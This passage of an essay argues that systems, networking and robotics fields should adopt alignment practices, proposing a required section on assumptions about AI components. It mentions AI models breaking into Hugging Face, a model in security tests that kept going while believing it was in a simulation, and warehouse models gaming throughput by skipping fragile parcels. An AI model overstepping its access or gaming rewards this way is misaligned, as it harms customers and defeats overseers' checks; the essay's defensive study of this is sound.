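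Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, contacted the Encore team with questions about the project's ethics. According to Bit by Bit's *6.2.3 Encore*, the researchers then limited their tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which browsers often contact anyway because so many pages include a "Like" button or a video.

SIGCOMM accepted the paper but printed a statement above it. The programme committee valued the technical work but found the paper controversial, largely because the field "does not yet have widely accepted guidelines or rules" for such experiments. University ethics boards hadn't provided that guidance either. Narayanan and Zevenbergen concluded in *No Encore for Encore?* that the study had significant benefits and didn't meet the standard definition of research on human subjects. A procedure for preventing harm existed, but its definitions left this case out, much as functional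 safety leaves out the abandoned vases.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute, SIGCOMM's organisers had regularly received submissions that raised ethical questions before Encore. ACM SIGCOMM's *Call for Participation* (2015) invited technical researchers and people who study ethics and law to a joint workshop at that year's conference. Some measurement researchers soon argued that every empirical paper should include a published ethics section, even when there were no issues to report. They thought this would make authors consider ethics, give reviewers something to assess and provide examples for newcomers. SIGCOMM and IMC now require an ethics statement from all authors.

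Examples set by published papers seem to have mattered most in spreading ethical practices among internet measurement researchers. In interviews for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), one researcher calls the Menlo Report "rather old" and another calls it the baseline. A third advises colleagues to see what the best papers do about ethics and copy that. Customs such as letting people opt out of a measurement have spread this way. The results are uneven, though, and some interviewees rely on common sense or learn about ethics only when they need to.

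Computer security took longer to make its own rules. Hantke and colleagues found that none of the four leading conferences mentioned research ethics in a call for papers until 2013, when one included a single sentence about it. No call cited the Menlo Report until 2022, ten years after its publication. At that pace, a rule about misalignment proposed today would reach every author in the late 2030s.

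### Hazard analysis in machine learning

Safety engineers have brought some of their methods to machine learning. In 2023 Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry about two kinds of hazard analysis. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts consider how each part of a system could fail and rate how serious, likely and detectable each failure is. In system-theoretic process analysis, they start from the losses that people want to avoid and examine each command that could lead to one. The second method was developed by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who had earlier tested whether separately written programs fail together.

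In the warehouse, one such command is "fetch this parcel". An analyst would ask what happens if the language model:

1. doesn't give the command when someone needs it
2. gives it when it is dangerous, for example when a worker is in the aisle
3. gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
4. lets the action stop too soon or go on too long

Analysts can find the problem with the vases by asking the first question, without asking what the model is aiming at, but someone has to list an undelivered parcel as a loss. Failure mode analysis could more easily miss the problem because every part of this warehouse works.

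Rismani's interviewees thought the two methods could help structure their assessments of social and ethical risks, but saw serious difficulties in fitting such careful procedures into the fast-moving machine learning industry. These were first reactions, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods work in practice.

### What helped these norms spread

| | Security sections | Networking's ethics statements | Hazard analysis in machine learning |
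|---|---|---|---|
| Visible incident | The Morris worm, then more frequent attacks | Encore | No single one |
| Gatekeeper | The group that approves internet standards | Programme committees | None for most products in 2023 |
| Form to fill in | Attacks in and out of scope | A statement about harm | A worksheet of failures or unsafe commands |
| Reviewers able to judge it | Security specialists | Some, with the Menlo Report as a guide | Mostly people from safety engineering |

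Adoption seems weakest in the one case without a gatekeeper. But three cases can't prove much, especially since all three concerns did spread to a new field. Other concerns may have had an incident, a gatekeeper and a form and still failed to spread. The order of events is more informative. Internet authors had a compulsory section for about ten years before they had a full guide to writing it, and for much of that time many left it nearly empty.

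There have now been visible incidents of misalignment, such as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The same committees could act as gatekeepers by asking about misalignment, but they have no form for this and no reviewers who could judge the answers.

A security reviewer can check whether a protocol sends passwords in plain text, which the 1997 workshop declared unacceptable in any protocol, but no reviewer can point to a line in a language model that shows it has the wrong goal. Passing a test is also weak evidence that the goal is right, because a model that has learned the wrong one may behave perfectly until conditions change, like the agent that went to the coin's old position.

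Security also benefits from attackers, who keep testing designers' claims. If a protocol's designers wrongly claim that nobody can forge its messages, someone will eventually forge one. A false claim that a warehouse model serves its customers may last much longer, because throughput looks excellent and customers whose vases arrive broken don't know about one another.

A security section required authors to state their assumptions and what would go wrong if those were mistaken, though it never proved that a protocol was secure. Reviewers can ask for the same information about an AI component.

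### What people could do now

| Means | Who can act | Main cost | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Governments and charities | Grants that other research doesn't get | Researchers relabel existing projects |
| Joint workshops and agendas | Conference organisers and funders | Travel and a few days of people's time | The same people meet and publish another agenda |
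| Conference rules | Programme chairs | Time for authors and reviewers | Authors paste in a standard sentence |
| Standards and procurement | Standards bodies and large customers | Slower and dearer purchases | Suppliers tick boxes about their own products |
| Researchers changing fields | Researchers, universities and fellowships | The old field loses an expert | People keep their old projects under a new title |

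Funding can attract researchers from these fields. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, with the charities Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It announced $10.9 million for the first projects that October and invited a second round of proposals in 2024. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which summarises a workshop of the programme's grant holders and other researchers, says most grant holders came from control theory, formal methods (proving that systems meet a specification) and cyber-physical systems (machines closely tied to software).

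It is less clear that the money led them to study misalignment. The workshop grouped definitions of safety into three kinds, concerning the states a system may enter, attackers, and the people who use it. None of these is specifically about systems that competently pursue the wrong aim. The participants came close when they said that a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe, since goal misgeneralisation works much like that. Bajcsy and Fisac, who knew the subject, took part, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the omission. It may have happened because the programme's stated subject was safety, and most engineers already have a meaning for that word.

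Two British programmes are closer to the subject. In 2024 the government's research agency, ARIA, launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million to develop AI whose behaviour comes with mathematical guarantees. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million and sought ideas from other disciplines, including complexity theory and game theory. A funder who wanted to reach the four fields could require each team to include one person who publishes in one of them and one who works on misalignment. To see whether this had worked, the funder would have to check what those people were studying two years after the grant ended.

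Workshops are easier to organise. The one in Philadelphia brought together about 80 people for a day. SIGCOMM held a workshop in 2015, before it adopted its current rule, though the Encore dispute was surely a bigger cause of that rule. Workshops probably achieve more when they inform a pending decision, so helping a programme chair word next year's call for papers is a better reason to meet than setting a new research agenda.

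Compulsory sections have the best evidence behind them. Conference rules got networking researchers to write about ethics, and the publication rules for internet standards got protocol designers to write about security. Conference rules affect researchers more than practising engineers, but procurement requirements can reach the engineers too. After hackers got into US government systems through software from the company SolarWinds in 2020, the government began asking its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. The weakness of this approach was that suppliers vouched for themselves. A warehouse owner could ask for something harder to fake, such as a daily report of the oldest parcel on the shelves, compiled from stock records and not by the language model. The owner could do this without waiting for a committee to agree on a definition of misalignment.

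Researchers who change fields take their knowledge with them, but it matters whether they stay in touch with their old field. Anca Dragan's move from robotics to AI safety brought a roboticist into alignment research, but it doesn't necessarily provide robotics conferences with a reviewer who knows about alignment. Zevenbergen may be a better model, because he took his questions to the engineers, got them to change an experiment, and organised discussions between the two groups. A fellowship could fund a year's work on alignment on condition that the researcher keeps reviewing for ICRA or SOSP. It would cost one salary, and it would be easy to check whether the researcher had kept reviewing.

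### A section on assumptions about the AI component

Suppose a systems or robotics conference required a section of up to 200 words from any paper in which a trained model influences what the system does. The section would answer four questions:

1. What does the AI component decide, and what can it change?
2. What did its developers train or instruct it to achieve, and what does that leave out?
3. Which of the paper's claims hold whatever the component does, and which depend on it behaving as intended?
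4. What measurement would reveal that it wasn't behaving as intended?

The authors of a paper on the warehouse's scheduler might write this:

> A language model decides which parcels to send to the scheduler. It can create and cancel jobs but cannot change stock records. Its developers trained it to maximise parcels moved per hour, with no penalty for parcels left behind. The robots never collide, whatever the model does, and every job it creates finishes unless it cancels the job. Throughput counts finished jobs, so it could rise if the model skipped slow parcels. In 1,000 simulated hours, an hourly comparison of the job list with the shelves found 12 parcels that had waited more than 24 hours, all of them fragile. Operators should run the same comparison and refer overdue parcels to a person.

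Authors who bought a commercial model often won't know how its developers trained it. They should be able to write "unknown", because that is useful to anyone who builds on their work.

The reviewer's test is to imagine replacing the AI component with one that does the worst its permissions allow. The reviewer decides which of the abstract's main claims would still be true and checks that the section agrees. Each claim that wouldn't be true should have a measurement that doesn't rely on the component's own reports or its reward.

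The sample passes. A hostile model could cancel every job for a fragile parcel. The claim about finishing would then fail, as the section says, but the comparison with the shelves would reveal the failure. An entry that said only "the planner uses a leading model that its developers have aligned with human values" would fail because it relies on another layer for protection without saying what protection that layer provides, a mistake Rescorla and Korver warned against.

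Reviewers in these fields could apply the test without any training in alignment. Distributed systems researchers already ask what happens if a computer sends arbitrary messages, and control engineers ask what happens under the worst disturbance. The test can show whether a paper relies on a model being aligned without saying so, but not whether the model is misaligned. It would also cover intruders and ordinary errors, so the second question is included to keep reviewers from overlooking unintended aims.

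It will be least informative for a robot in which a single network turns camera images into movements. Hardly any claim about such a robot holds in the worst case, so the authors would have to write that everything depends on the model. Reviewers shouldn't penalize them for this, but they should examine the fourth answer more closely.

The section would add a modest amount of work. If half of OSDI's 669 submissions in 2026 had needed it, and each section had taken two hours to write and ten minutes for each of three reviewers to assess, the total would have been about 840 hours, or two and a half hours for each of those papers. To discourage empty entries, the conference could exempt papers without a trained model, so that nobody has a reason to paste in a stock sentence. Authors who say that none of their claims depend on the model would have to explain why, as Claise and colleagues propose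 for operations. Publishing the questions several months before the deadline would give teams time to add a missing measurement.

A good measure of success would be the share of papers that report at least one measurement of something the AI component's objective leaves out, such as the longest wait. Counting the papers that include the section would be a worse measure, because Postel's RFC would have passed. Readers could compare papers from the year before the rule with papers from two years after. If the share doubled from 20 to 40 percent, about 80 papers from each year would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. News about AI could produce the same rise, so the readers should also check a similar conference without the rule. The work is feasible, since *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reviewed 1,154 papers for their discussion of ethics.

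A second measure would be modeled on the QUIC study. Many systems researchers release their code, so another team could take the assumptions in each section, try to turn them into tests, and record how many hold. The conference should decide in advance what result would make it drop the rule. For example, it could drop the 200-word section if after three years most entries were interchangeable and the share of papers with an outside measurement hadn't changed.

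### Whose safety practice?

Engineers might reasonably object that alignment research is less rigorous than their own fields. Robotics and control engineering have protective stops, proofs and decades of accident investigations, while alignment research has no agreed test for whether a model is aligned. A team with one week for safety work might spend it debating what goals its model has and put off measuring how long the robot arm takes to stop. Worse, a manager who hears that a model is "aligned" might decide that the independent safeguard is unnecessary. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software instead of protective circuits, and patients died.

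Fiebig and colleagues found that designers of Internet protocols first ignored attackers, then overcorrected with protocols so complicated that operators left the security features unused. Participants in the Philadelphia workshop had a similar worry about AI, that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe.

The objection is a good reason to be careful about how a requirement is worded and what it replaces. The section on assumptions never uses the word "misalignment", and it shouldn't replace any existing analysis. A team that has already done a hazard analysis could summarise and refer to it. A good answer should never count as a reason to remove a safeguard.

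Engineers in these fields have reason to take up misalignment, because alignment research covers failures that their own methods mostly leave out. Those methods usually treat a fault as random or as caused by an outsider. Alignment researchers have studied systems that search for whatever raises their score, including gaps that no designer noticed, and that can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. A hazard analyst who knows this would also ask, for each command a model can issue, whether the model would score better by not issuing it. For example, a model that loses points for breakages could score better by never telling a robot to fetch a fragile parcel.

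Alignment researchers have at least as much to learn from these fields. Safety engineers had warned for decades against relying on one layer of defence, as Anthropic largely did in its security tests. Hazard analysis, independent safeguards and writing down the assumptions built into each component about the others would all have applied to those tests. A joint workshop could start with that case, with network engineers explaining how they would have isolated the test environment and alignment researchers explaining why a model that believed it was in a simulation kept going.
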